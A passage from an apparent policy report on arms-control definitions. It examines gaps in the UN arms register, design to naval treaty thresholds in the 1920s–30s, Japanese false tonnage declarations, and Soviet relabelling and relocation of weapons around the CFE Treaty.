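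Another worry is that other bodies borrow the Register's definitions. In October 2025 Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it valued the Register but was sceptical of attempts to expand its scope. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's reason was that states had used the Register for purposes outside its remit, including to set the terms of arms embargoes.

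The same concern had come up in 2016, when experts noted that the Security Council had used the definitions in only two embargoes. These were probably the ones on North Korea in 2006 and Iran in 2010, as both resolutions refer to the Register. The Iran resolution banned sales of missiles as the Register defines them. That definition left out ground-to-air missiles like those of the S-300, a truck-mounted Russian air-defence system that Iran had ordered, so the embargo did not cover the system. Russia stopped the sale anyway, by its own decree, later that year.

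So governments have a reason to resist a wider definition even if they would not mind disclosing the weapons it would add. But the Security Council can write any list it wants into an embargo, and Russia can veto the embargo. The 2016 group recorded a similar reply, that the Council could use one category, several or all of them as the situation required. Russia's objection therefore helps explain its caution, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the Register as it is.

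Some governments also fear the disclosure itself. In 2016 the experts acknowledged that security concerns sometimes led states to submit incomplete returns. They considered this acceptable in a voluntary scheme because a partial report builds more confidence than none. If they are right, the case against longer lists is weaker, because a government can leave out an item it considers too sensitive and still report the rest.

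### Does "concealment" describe the intent?

The definitions leave a lot of military equipment out of the registers. It is harder to establish whether anyone designed them to do so, and the people who first drew the lines may have had different aims from those who have kept them.

The original lines were probably drawn to suit the treaty, not to hide mortar sales to Africa. Negotiators chose 100 mm for a treaty about armoured warfare in central Europe, and in a European army of 1990 an 81 mm mortar was a minor infantry weapon. The threshold left a serious gap when the UN applied it to countries where such mortars were much of the artillery. The founders also announced that they meant to add to the list, which suggests they were not trying to hide arms sales.

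The case for intent rests on what governments did after the lines were drawn. By 2000 they knew that refuelling aircraft and other support equipment escaped the count, and they have declined to change that ever since. The few states that own large fleets of tankers and flying command posts gain most from the omission. Several of them have had experts in these expert groups, where a single refusal can block a change. The weaker request for data on national production also favours countries with their own arms industries. On this reading, a gap that governments know about, benefit from and repeatedly decline to close is deliberate, whoever first made it.

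That argument shows that governments accepted the omissions knowingly, but not that they did so to hide anything. The expert reports seldom identify who held a view (the usual phrase is "the view was noted"), so outsiders cannot check whether opposition to counting tankers came from the countries that owned them. Russia did publicly cite embargoes as its reason. The groups have also published lists of what the Register misses, including the functions of the aircraft and the tonnage of the boats, so any foreign ministry can read them and ask its neighbour about the missing equipment.

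The definitions can therefore fairly be said to conceal weapons, but it is unproven that governments intended this. Secrecy probably influenced some governments, particularly on holdings, where the 2003 and 2016 groups both recorded security sensitivities. Governments also had other motives, which would have been enough to produce a deadlock.

### The same lines in a treaty

The Register's wording has also had legal force since the Arms Trade Treaty took effect on 24 December 2014. The treaty requires its members to control exports of eight categories of arms, the Register's seven plus small arms and light weapons. Article 5 lets each member write its own definitions, but for the first seven categories these may not cover less than the Register's descriptions did when the treaty took effect. The drafters presumably fixed a date so that a later group of UN experts could not change members'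 legal duties by revising the Register.

The minimum thus includes the 75 mm and 500-tonne limits and shoulder-fired missiles, but not the drone clauses of 2016 and 2022. A member could argue that armed drones were covered anyway, because the 2013 experts had already interpreted the old wording to include them, but another could reply that this was only advice on how to report. Governments may control more than the minimum, and the treaty encourages them to.

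The 2025 review suggests that freezing the text has not made the Register much easier to change, even though widening a category there no longer adds to anyone's duties under the treaty. The freeze has also left the treaty with an ageing list. Its members took up that problem in March 2026, but spent much of the discussion on a more basic one, which is that many of them still have no comprehensive national control list, the document customs officers and exporters use to check which goods need a licence. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo were still compiling theirs, and all three found it hard to match their national categories to the treaty's.

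The members disagreed about what to do next. According to Control Arms' summary of the talks, some wanted an informal technical group to carry on the work. Others objected that it would cost money, might duplicate work elsewhere and should wait for the treaty's five-year strategy, due for adoption by 2027. The working group advised the August conference to continue the discussion and put off any decision on a technical group. Control Arms complained that repeated calls for "continued dialogue" would broaden the agenda without giving it a direction.

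Shared paperwork also ties the two schemes together. The Arms Trade Treaty's *Working Group on Transparency and Reporting Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) notes that about half of the members that report allow the treaty's secretariat to forward their reports to the UN as their Register returns. If only the Register widened a category, those governments could have to file two forms instead of one.

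## Do states design weapons to fit under a limit?

The UN Register gives a state little reason to build a weapon around its thresholds. A navy that chooses a 510-tonne gunboat over a 490-tonne one has, at most, one more ship to report. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are a better test because they also set ceilings. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size of their warships and the total tonnage of some classes, and to notify each other of many of the ships they built. A slightly heavier ship could use up part of a fixed allowance or break the treaty. Naval architects therefore had a strong reason to design to the threshold, which means building an item so that its measured value falls just on the unregulated side of a limit.

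### What the treaties counted

The Washington treaty of February 1922 mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of replacement capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate totals, and Japan's was 81,000 tons.

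The treaty barred warships other than capital ships and carriers from exceeding 10,000 tons or carrying guns above 8 inches, but it did not limit their number. The negotiators knew about this gap. *The Japanese Developments* (MacDonald, 1962), a history written for a US Navy magazine, recounts that on Christmas Eve 1921 Britain refused any limit on these vessels because France was demanding 90,000 tons of submarines. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the agreed ratios could not be extended to other kinds of ship.

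The notification rules had the same gap. Governments had to tell each other the tonnage and main dimensions of new capital ships and carriers, but not of the cruisers they built for themselves. Under the London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, Britain, the United States and Japan accepted totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and governments had to notify each such vessel within a month of starting it and again within a month of completing it. But vessels exempt from the limits were also exempt from notification, so a navy that fitted a ship into an exempt class could build it without using any of its allowance or telling its rivals.

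### A weight without fuel

The treaties measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a complete ship with its crew, engines, weapons, ammunition and stores, ready for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare fresh water for its boilers). According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the obvious alternative was to include a fixed fraction of a ship's fuel and supplies, but the American delegates objected. Counting fuel would have most disadvantaged navies whose ships had to cross the Pacific.

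Standard displacement excluded fuel, so a designer who wanted more range had to account only for the extra steel around the tanks. The Japanese carrier Ryūjō could hold about 2,490 tons of oil, equal to almost a third of its planned standard displacement. Armour, guns and engines counted in full, so designers tried to save weight on the hull itself.

The definition could also make ships less stable. Fuel usually sits low in a ship, where its weight helps keep the ship upright, whereas guns and turrets sit high. Builders can correct a top-heavy ship by fixing ballast, or dead weight, in the bottom of the hull. But ballast counted as part of the complete ship, so a designer close to the limit had a reason to leave it out.

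Foreign navies could check a declared tonnage only roughly. A ship's displacement is approximately:

length × beam × draught × block coefficient × 1.025

The beam is the ship's width and the draught is its depth below the waterline. The block coefficient is the share of the box formed by length, beam and draught that the hull fills, about half for a fast warship, and 1.025 is the weight in tonnes of a cubic metre of seawater. A Japanese torpedo boat of 1933 was 79 metres long at the waterline, 7.4 metres wide and 2.5 metres deep, which gives about 750 tonnes. That matches its published weight with full tanks, but its standard displacement was only about 544 tonnes. An outsider would have had to guess the difference, and nobody could watch the ship float in its standard condition, since a warship cannot go to sea without fuel. If a government understated the boat's weight by a tenth, the hull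 would sit only about 25 centimetres deeper than declared.

### Cruisers at 10,000 tons

The clearest sign that a limit has shaped a weapon is bunching, where unusually many items fall just on the favourable side of the line. The London treaty shows bunching in heavy cruisers, those with guns above 6.1 inches. The three navies' allowances largely reflected the ships they had already built or planned under the 1922 rules.

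| Navy | Heavy cruisers allowed | Total tonnage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 10,000 |
| British Commonwealth | 15 | 146,800 | 9,787 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 9,033 |

The lower averages come from a few smaller ships. Japan's total equals eight cruisers of 10,000 tons plus four earlier ones of 7,100 tons. The British total matches thirteen of 10,000 tons and two of 8,400. By this reckoning, 39 of the 45 permitted ships were at the maximum. These figures are nominal, and some ships weighed less in practice. The Pensacola, the first American cruiser built to the treaty limits, weighed roughly 9,100 tons.

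Bunching can arise in two ways. A navy that would otherwise have built 12,000-ton cruisers might shrink its designs to fit the limit, while one that would have been content with 7,000 tons might enlarge its designs to match its rivals. Before 1922 the biggest recent cruisers, Britain's Hawkins class, were just under 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, and most others were far smaller. This suggests that the limit led navies to build many cruisers larger than they otherwise would have. John Jordan's *Warships After Washington* describes how the treaty encouraged ingenious attempts to get the most power out of a ship within the rules, and increased the emphasis on large cruisers.

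The 1930 treaty capped the number of heavy cruisers, which it defined as cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan gave each ship of its Mogami class fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, so they counted as light cruisers. After leaving the treaties, Japan replaced the guns on each ship with ten 8-inch guns.

### The Ryūjō, a carrier that did not count

Under the 1922 definition, an aircraft carrier had to exceed 10,000 tons and be "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft". A smaller ship with the same purpose did not legally count as a carrier, so it used up none of Japan's 81,000-ton carrier allowance. Two carriers, the Akagi and the Kaga, already took up about two-thirds of that allowance by their official tonnage.

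Japan planned the Ryūjō at about 8,000 tons to exploit this gap. Navypedia, an online reference on warships, dates the order to the 1927 building programme. The Mitsubishi shipyard began work in November 1929 on a lightly built ship with a single hangar and almost no protection. The new London treaty, signed in April 1930, defined a carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The Ryūjō was still legal, but it now counted toward Japan's carrier tonnage limit.

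During construction, the navy doubled the Ryūjō's planned number of aircraft to 48, perhaps because the ship would now use up part of the allowance. The extra aircraft needed a second hangar on top of the first, which raised the ship's sides from 4.6 metres above the water to 14.9. On such a narrow hull, this made the ship dangerously top-heavy. The Ryūjō entered service in May 1933, and within about a year it was back in a shipyard for ballast and bulges (hollow additions to the sides that widen and steady the hull).

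Japan declared the ship's displacement as 8,000 tons, but Navypedia puts it close to 10,000. Further changes in 1936 raised it to about 10,400. Even under the old definition, the finished ship would eventually have exceeded the limit its designers meant to stay under.

Japan completed no other carrier of this type, so the new wording seems to have worked. But it still covered only ships designed exclusively to carry aircraft, so a cruiser with a flight deck still counted as a cruiser. The treaty let each of the three main navies fit such decks to up to a quarter of its permitted cruiser tonnage.

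### The Tomozuru and the 600-ton line

The 1930 treaty exempted all surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever their weapons. Between 600 and 2,000 tons, a warship was exempt only if it had no torpedo tubes, no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches and a designed speed of 20 knots or less. A fast torpedo boat of 600 tons could therefore lose its exemption by gaining one ton, and it would then count as a destroyer.

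Japan had an allowance of 105,500 tons for destroyers. The Failure Knowledge Database's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a Japanese record of an engineering accident, explains that the navy wanted a new 1,000-ton type in its 1931 plan, but the limit on total tonnage left no room for it. The navy instead ordered the much smaller Chidori class of torpedo boats, which were to do the work of small destroyers near the Japanese coast. It asked for 30 knots, a range of 3,000 miles, three 12.7 cm guns and four torpedo tubes on 600 tons. The twenty boats it planned would have added 12,000 tons that did not count towards the limit, equal to 11 per cent of the destroyer allowance.

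The builders saved weight with welding and light alloys and kept the planned displacement to 527 tons. But the guns were the same turreted type that full-sized destroyers carried, and several departments added equipment. When the builders weighed the first boat after its launch in April 1933, it was 30 tons too heavy and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. In trials that autumn, it rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the navy stopped the test. The builders added bulges to the hull, the boat then passed, and the navy accepted it in November.

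The Tomozuru, the third boat, joined the fleet in late February 1934. On 12 March, it was returning from an exercise off Sasebo in rough weather, with all its torpedoes on board but little fuel or water low in the hull to steady it. Its signal light went out at 4.12 a.m. Searchers later found the boat upside down, and a hundred men had died.

The database blames both the officers who demanded too many weapons and the shipbuilders who gave way. That seems fair, because the treaty did not require destroyer guns on a 600-ton hull, although it did count a heavier, safer boat against the allowance. After the accident, the navy fitted smaller guns, removed half the torpedo tubes and added ballast, which cut the boats' range almost by half. It also cancelled the sixteen boats it had not yet built. Their replacements, the Ōtori class, weighed about 840 tons, which suggests that the navy could not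 build a seaworthy boat with most of these weapons under the limit.

It is uncertain whether the original boats met the limit. The Evening Post's *All Hands Lost* (1934), a New Zealand newspaper report from the day after the accident, called the Tomozuru "a 527 tonner", which was the planned figure. With the 30 extra tons, the class would still have been exempt, but other accounts put the excess at about 90 tons, which would have taken the boats past 600 tons.

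A typhoon exposed more weak ships in September 1935, when it caught a Japanese fleet on exercise and tore the bows off two destroyers. In *The 4th Fleet incident*, Kobayashi partly blames the treaties, because limits on total tonnage led the navy to demand more fighting power from each ship at the expense of its structure. The connection is less direct than with the Tomozuru, since the two destroyers belonged to a class designed in the 1920s, when no treaty limited destroyers. Kobayashi also describes a technical error. Shipbuilders calculated hull strength for waves twenty times as long as they were high, but typhoon waves near Japan were closer to ten times, which increased the stress on the forward part of these ships by 69 per cent. The storm also damaged the Ryūjō and the Mogami, which Japan had designed around treaty limits.

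### Auxiliaries that could become carriers

From 1930, the London treaty counted aircraft carriers of any weight toward its limits, but not supply ships that might later be converted into carriers. It exempted naval vessels "not specifically built as fighting ships" if they met a list of conditions. They could not have armour or torpedo tubes, exceed 20 knots, operate more than three aircraft or have equipment for landing aircraft on board. These conditions covered the ship as built and took no account of how easily a shipyard could alter it. The 1922 treaty had banned almost all peacetime preparations for converting merchant ships into warships, but neither treaty had a similar rule for a navy's own auxiliary ships.

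Japan used this gap through what Haze Gray's *Auxiliary Seaplane Carriers* calls a "Shadow Program". It designed the seaplane carriers Chitose and Chiyoda so that shipyards could easily turn them into oil tankers, submarine tenders or light aircraft carriers. Three submarine tenders, the Taigei, Tsurugisaki and Takasaki, could also be easily converted. All five became carriers, each able to carry about 30 aircraft. Together they weighed around 61,000 tons as carriers, three-quarters of Japan's carrier allowance under the treaty.

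Calling the two seaplane carriers "auxiliary" makes their legal position seem clearer than it was. When they entered service in 1938, they had four catapults, 24 floatplanes and a speed of nearly 29 knots, so they would have failed several of the treaty's conditions. But by then the treaties no longer bound Japan. Work on the Chiyoda had begun on 14 December 1936, only 17 days before the treaties expired. A government could start a ship in an exempt class and change the design once the limits lapsed, and a rival could not prove the original intent.

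The conversions also took longer than the idea of a hidden carrier fleet suggests. MacDonald dates work on the Takasaki from January to December 1940 and on the Tsurugisaki from January 1941 to January 1942. Only one of the five was in service as a carrier when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Haze Gray describes the careers of the two former seaplane carriers as short and unproductive.

### Lawful design and false declaration

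Designing a ship to fit under a limit was lawful, but knowingly understating its weight was not. Japan did both, sometimes with the same ship. The figures below are standard displacements in tons.

| Ship | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Kaga | 26,900 | over 30,000 |
| Ryūjō | 8,000 | about 10,000 |
| Sōryū | 10,050 | about 18,000 |
| Hiryū | 10,050 | about 18,500 |
| Mogami-class cruisers | 8,500 | about 11,000 |

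The figures for the Kaga, Sōryū and Hiryū are MacDonald's. Later histories give somewhat lower actual weights for the Sōryū and Hiryū, but still more than one and a half times the declared figure. Even at their actual weights, both were legal as single carriers, so the lie mattered because of the limit on total carrier tonnage. By MacDonald's figures, the three ships and the Akagi together displaced more than 96,000 tons, against an allowance of 81,000. Japan completed the Sōryū and Hiryū only after the treaties had lapsed, so the four were never in service together under the limit. But it had begun both ships while it was still bound to declare their planned tonnage.

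Japan committed two breaches with its Mogami-class cruisers, which exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for any cruiser and were heavier than declared. Italy's Zara-class cruisers also exceeded the limit by more than 1,000 tons.

A ship can be overweight without any dishonesty. Warships tend to gain weight during construction, as the first Chidori did, and a government may not know the final figure until its builders have weighed the vessel. The declaration becomes dishonest when officials know the new figure but keep reporting the old one. The Sōryū's error of nearly 80 per cent was too large to be an accident, though an excess of a few per cent could be.

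Outsiders can find a lawful gap by reading the treaty, and diplomats can close it by changing the wording, as they did for small carriers eight years after the Washington treaty. False figures are harder to detect. A 1938 newspaper report, *Unfit for the Sea?*, repeated London rumours that the Mogami-class cruisers were unstable but gave their weight as 8,500 tons. MacDonald notes that the true tonnage of the Sōryū and Hiryū became known only after the Second World War. Better definitions would not have revealed the true size of any of these ships, because the treaties gave no one the right to go aboard and measure them.

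### Did the limits work all the same?

Most of these examples concern ships of modest size. The treaties did much better at their main purpose, which was to stop a race in battleships. The lists attached to the 1922 treaty committed Britain, the United States and Japan to dispose of 45 completed capital ships at once. They also stopped 31 more that were under construction or planned, although the Americans and Japanese each turned two of the unfinished hulls into carriers. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start a new capital ship for ten years, and in 1930 the three largest navies extended this ban to the end of 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) presents the treaties as an example of how such agreements can benefit both sides. A Naval Gazing article (2019) acknowledges extensive cheating but considers it unfair to call the treaties ineffective.

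Critics can reply that money and effort moved elsewhere. Jordan's second volume, *Warships After London* (2020), points to the 1922 treaty's failure to restrain submarines and other smaller warships. The treaty set no limit on the number of heavy cruisers. The 45 permitted in 1930 came to 435,200 tons of new building, as much as twelve battleships of the maximum size.

The heavy cruisers still added up to much less tonnage than the treaty stopped. Even at 35,000 tons each, the 31 abandoned capital ships would have come to almost 1.1 million tons, and many of the designs were larger. The heavy cruisers equal about 40 per cent of that, and the navies would have built some of them anyway. A cruiser was also a poor replacement for a battleship. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its calibre, so a 16-inch shell weighs about eight times as much as an 8-inch one. But governments were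 short of money after the First World War and would probably have cancelled some of the 31 capital ships even without the treaty.

Later treaties also narrowed the gaps. After 1922 navies could build any number of 10,000-ton cruisers, but after 1930 the main exemptions covered boats of 600 tons and slow auxiliaries. A third treaty in 1936, which Japan did not join, capped new cruisers at 8,000 tons and barred new battleships below 17,500 tons, to prevent navies from building ships of intermediate size and disputing their class. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the text of that agreement, sets the line for "small craft" at just 100 tons.

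Japan eventually escaped the limits on its largest ships by leaving the treaties. It gave notice in December 1934, and its obligations ended two years later. In 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

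## Do states relabel or move weapons to take them out of a count?

Once a state has built its weapons, it can no longer design them to fit a limit, but it may be able to relabel them, which means taking them out of a count by changing their owner, stated purpose or location. The Soviet Union did this on a large scale around the signing of the CFE Treaty on 19 November 1990. Unlike the naval treaties, the CFE Treaty came with detailed data exchanges and a right of inspection, so other governments could see much of what was happening. Russia had abandoned the treaty by 2015 (Wilcox 2020, *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*). It formally withdrew in November 2023, after which NATO's members suspended the treaty.

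### What counted, and where

The treaty limited five kinds of weapon that the UN Register later adopted as categories. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) gives the limits for each alliance as 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No country could have much more than a third of the two alliances' combined total. The treaty counted only weapons on land between the Atlantic and the Urals, so it did not limit tanks stored just east of the Urals.

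The negotiators took some care over the gaps between categories. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report *Inspections and Verification* recounts that NATO first wanted to define a tank as weighing at least 26 tonnes, which could have exempted light tanks from the cuts. The two sides settled on 16.5 tonnes. They also classed lighter vehicles with a 75 mm gun, down to six tonnes, as armoured combat vehicles, so an army that trimmed a tank to 16 tonnes would only move it into another limited category.

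Article III, the main counting rule, covers every item that meets a definition and is in the treaty area, and then lists seven exceptions:

- items still in manufacture or related testing
- items used only for research and development
- items in historical collections
- decommissioned items awaiting disposal
- items awaiting export, or under refurbishment for it
- armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters that belong to internal security forces
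- items crossing the area within seven days

States could use each exception to hide weapons from the count, and the treaty limited several of them. A state could have no more than 250 decommissioned items awaiting disposal, or one per cent of its holdings if that was more. If its internal security forces had over 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles (troop carriers with a cannon), the excess counted. A government that transferred tanks or artillery from its army to an organisation outside its conventional forces had to tell the other parties by the day the transfer took effect. But the treaty set no numerical limit on ordinary armoured personnel carriers held by internal security forces, and did not require states to give notice when they transferred them.

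### Across the Urals before the signing

The table shows Soviet holdings in the treaty area. The 1988 and 1990 figures come from the 1991 SIPRI Yearbook, as cited in a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website.

| Category | July 1988 | November 1990 | Soviet limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 13,150 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 20,000 |
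| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 13,175 |

Declared Soviet holdings fell by more than half before the treaty became binding, but most of the weapons that left the count still existed. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government acknowledged that it had moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery beyond the Urals between January 1989 and the treaty's signing. Of these 57,300 items, 20,800 went to units in the east and 29,500 went into storage. The army kept the other 7,000, all artillery, for replacement and repair.

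The timing mattered because the treaty required each state to eliminate at least the difference between its limit and the holdings it declared at signature or when the treaty took effect, whichever were greater. A tank that left Europe before the treaty was signed on 19 November 1990 therefore never entered the calculation. The Soviet Union was only 653 artillery pieces over its limit when it signed. If the 25,000 pieces it moved had still been in Europe, it would have had to eliminate more than 25,600.

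The Soviet government attributed the move to its own force cuts, its withdrawal from Eastern Europe and a new defensive doctrine. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) accepts that unilateral cuts and withdrawal agreements partly explain the move, but adds that the Soviet defence establishment wanted to avoid destroying the equipment. American officials had predicted that the treaty would eliminate about 100,000 Soviet items, but it required the elimination of only about 23,000. The withdrawals from Hungary and Czechoslovakia would have happened without a treaty, but they do not explain why so much of the equipment went past the Urals.

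The move was lawful because nobody had yet signed the treaty. In March 1991 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that it was "not illegal under the treaty" but created a potentially threatening stockpile just outside the area the treaty covered (Hansard, 1991). The threat was probably modest. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that American satellites had found many of the weapons rusting outdoors in Siberia, and that the Pentagon thought the Soviet Union would need two years to rebuild a force that could threaten Western Europe.

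In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 items beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised not to store the rest as complete sets for military units, since that would have made them easier to bring back quickly. These were political commitments, and foreign inspectors had no right to check them on site. Russia, which inherited them, announced six weeks before the deadline that it could not afford to finish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* reports that a Russian general played down the danger by saying that weather and neglect had made the weapons effectively useless. In 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000.

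The United States also planned to avoid destroying weapons. It intended to give 1,993 tanks, 636 armoured combat vehicles and 339 pieces of artillery to allies such as Turkey and Greece, which left it with nothing it had to destroy. But the recipients had to scrap older equipment in exchange, and the transferred weapons still counted towards NATO's ceiling, whereas the Soviet Union's weapons left the count altogether.

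### Three divisions join the navy

The Soviet high command also reassigned three motor-rifle divisions, army units with tanks and mechanised infantry, to the navy's coastal defence and naval infantry. The divisions and their weapons remained in Europe. When the 22 signatories exchanged data at the signing, the Soviet Union left more than 6,000 items out of its total, saying they belonged to organisations the treaty did not cover. These organisations were the navy's land units, the Strategic Rocket Forces (which ran the land-based nuclear missiles), civil defence, internal security bodies and DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society.

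In February 1991 the Soviet Union conceded that DOSAAF's equipment counted, along with the tanks and artillery of internal security bodies. It still excluded almost 5,500 items. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives the numbers for the three main holders:

| Holder | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
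| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |

The naval infantry and the rocket forces already had vehicles of their own, so not all of this was relabelling. The coastal defence figures look more suspicious, because 813 tanks across three divisions is 271 each, roughly what an ordinary motor-rifle division had.

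The Soviet Union made the legal argument that the treaty excluded all naval forces, including their tanks on land. This had some basis, since the negotiating mandate had left out naval forces as such. Dmitriy Yazov, the defence minister, told American negotiators in December 1990 that a future treaty on naval forces might cover the equipment.

The other 21 signatories, including Moscow's former allies, replied that Article III applied to *all* tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery in the area unless an exception covered them. None of the seven exceptions mentions naval infantry or coastal defence. The treaty also defines a tank by its weight, gun and tracks, regardless of who owns it.

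A side agreement on naval aircraft is also evidence against the Soviet reading. It let each alliance keep up to 430 land-based naval aircraft outside the limits, with no more than 400 for any one country. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, it was meant to stop the Soviet Union from moving aircraft from its air force to its navy. The negotiators would hardly have needed the agreement if naval ownership had already exempted a weapon. They had foreseen this kind of transfer with aircraft a few weeks before the dispute over tanks began.

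### The settlement of June 1991

The dispute held up the treaty for almost seven months. James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, told Yazov that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". (The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* attributes a similar phrase to Yazov, about disarming the divisions.) On 14 February 1991 Secretary of State James Baker announced that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate. In late May Mikhail Gorbachev sent the chief of his general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders to settle it.

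The two governments designed the settlement so that neither had to give up its reading of Article III. On 14 June the Soviet Union made a legally binding statement "outside the framework of the Treaty". It could leave the weapons with the naval infantry and coastal defence units, but its total holdings, including those weapons, had to stay within its overall limits. It therefore had to cut a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery, 3,738 items in all.

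The Soviet Union had to make half of the tank and artillery cuts inside the treaty area. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, records that the Soviet negotiators agreed to round the tank share up from 466.5 to 467. The Soviet Union could move the other half of the weapons east of the Urals if it destroyed or converted an equal number there.

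The most important clause for the future provided that land-based weapons in the treaty's categories would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a specific exemption applied. Civil defence equipment had no exemption, so it counted. The clause also meant that Moscow could not reopen the argument by transferring a division to another organisation.

The Soviet Union still kept 1,701 of the 5,439 items in the table, or 31 per cent, out of the count through the relabelling and the wider legal claim. These were the rocket forces' personnel carriers, which stayed outside the limits under the exception for internal security, although their number could not rise. American officials accepted this partly because they worried about who would guard Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became unstable. The Soviet Union also met 753 of the 3,738 extra cuts by altering vehicles instead of destroying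 them or converting them to civilian use.

The naval units were also exempt from routine inspection. Each state had to open a set share of its declared units to foreign inspectors and could not refuse, but the naval infantry and coastal defence units were subject only to "challenge" inspections, which the host could refuse. Soviet negotiators did agree that systematic refusals would amount to rejecting their obligations.

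The naval claim gained the Soviet Union little and damaged its relations with 21 other governments for months. The move across the Urals involved more than ten times as many weapons and largely succeeded. The Soviet Union made that move before signing, across an undisputed boundary, whereas the naval claim depended on an exception that was not in the treaty text.

### Vehicles that look alike

Armies use the hull of a troop carrier for many other vehicles, such as command posts, radio stations and repair vehicles, which can be hard to tell from the carrier from outside. Counting all of these vehicles would use up an army's allowance on support vehicles, but if none of them counted, the army could keep troop carriers out of the count by labelling them as radio vehicles.

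The treaty dealt with this by creating a separate class of "look-alikes". A look-alike had the same chassis as a limited vehicle and resembled it externally, but had no gun of 20 mm or more and was built or modified so that it could not carry an infantry squad. Look-alikes did not count towards the limits, but states still had to declare them and open them to inspection, so a vehicle that left the count remained visible.

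The signatories agreed on a list of existing types, so that governments did not each have to apply this definition alone. One part of the list named vehicles subject to the limits, and another named look-alikes. Every version of a listed troop carrier counted unless the look-alike part named that version. A list like this would have removed the doubt about the M577A2 command post carriers in the American return to the UN Register, because the signatories' list names command post versions of the M113, and the M577A2 belongs to the M113 family.

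Each government also had to supply photographs of its types from the side, front and top, with a measuring stick for scale. For look-alikes, it had to add a photograph of the interior showing the distinguishing feature, so that an inspector could look inside and compare. When a new type or version entered service, its owner had to notify the other parties, who had to begin updating the list within 60 days. Updates needed every party's consent but no amendment to the treaty. The same approach might suit a list of AI chips.

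A troop carrier and a look-alike could differ very little. The treaty let states turn the MT-LB, a light Soviet tracked carrier, into a look-alike by removing the seats along the left side and welding ammunition racks in their place at six or more points. The 753 vehicles in the June settlement went through this procedure. A workshop could presumably cut the welds and put the seats back, so the change removed less military capability than scrapping would have. But the vehicle would then no longer match its photograph, and its owner would have to hide it from inspectors or explain the change.

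The procedure was stricter for aircraft. A state could reclassify up to 550 combat-capable trainers as unarmed, but only if they were one of seven named models. It had to remove the weapon mountings, aiming equipment and wiring. Other parties could send inspectors to watch the certification and then had 30 days to object.

The list of types includes the Mi-8, a Soviet transport helicopter, both among the multi-purpose attack helicopters and among the support helicopters that did not count, because only some versions carried guided weapons. It was therefore impossible to tell from the name alone which kind a particular aircraft was. Ambulances built on troop carrier hulls were neither limited vehicles nor look-alikes, so states did not have to declare them under either heading.

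### How the other governments found out

The other governments learned of the transfer to the navy mainly because the Soviet Union reported the weapons while denying that they counted. The treaty required data on how each state organised its forces as well as on how many weapons it had, so a division missing from the army's figures would have raised questions. Inspectors did not uncover the transfer, because their visits began in July 1992, a year after the settlement. But the prospect of inspections may also have made an open legal argument look safer than hiding three divisions.

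Any party to the treaty could take such questions to the Joint Consultative Group, a standing committee of all the parties. The United States, Germany, Canada and Britain did so within weeks. Governments had 90 days to correct their first figures, so the Soviet Union had to restate its position in February.

Satellites and other intelligence were a useful but rough check. At first, American estimates of Soviet weapons in the area differed from the Soviet declaration by 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the gap had shrunk to 2,000 or 3,000. A critical statement attached to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report still put it at 18,000, though it claimed conclusive evidence for only about 4,000. It also quoted the acting director of central intelligence, who testified that some weapons bound for the Urals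 had arrived a month or so after the signing. That testimony suggests that some of the Soviet data was false, a separate matter from the legal claim about the navy. Estimates with errors this large could not have shown by themselves that 933 naval tanks were missing from the total.

Detection alone also did not change the count. The Soviet Union conceded after the United States refused to ratify a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. Members of a voluntary register have no comparable benefit to withhold.

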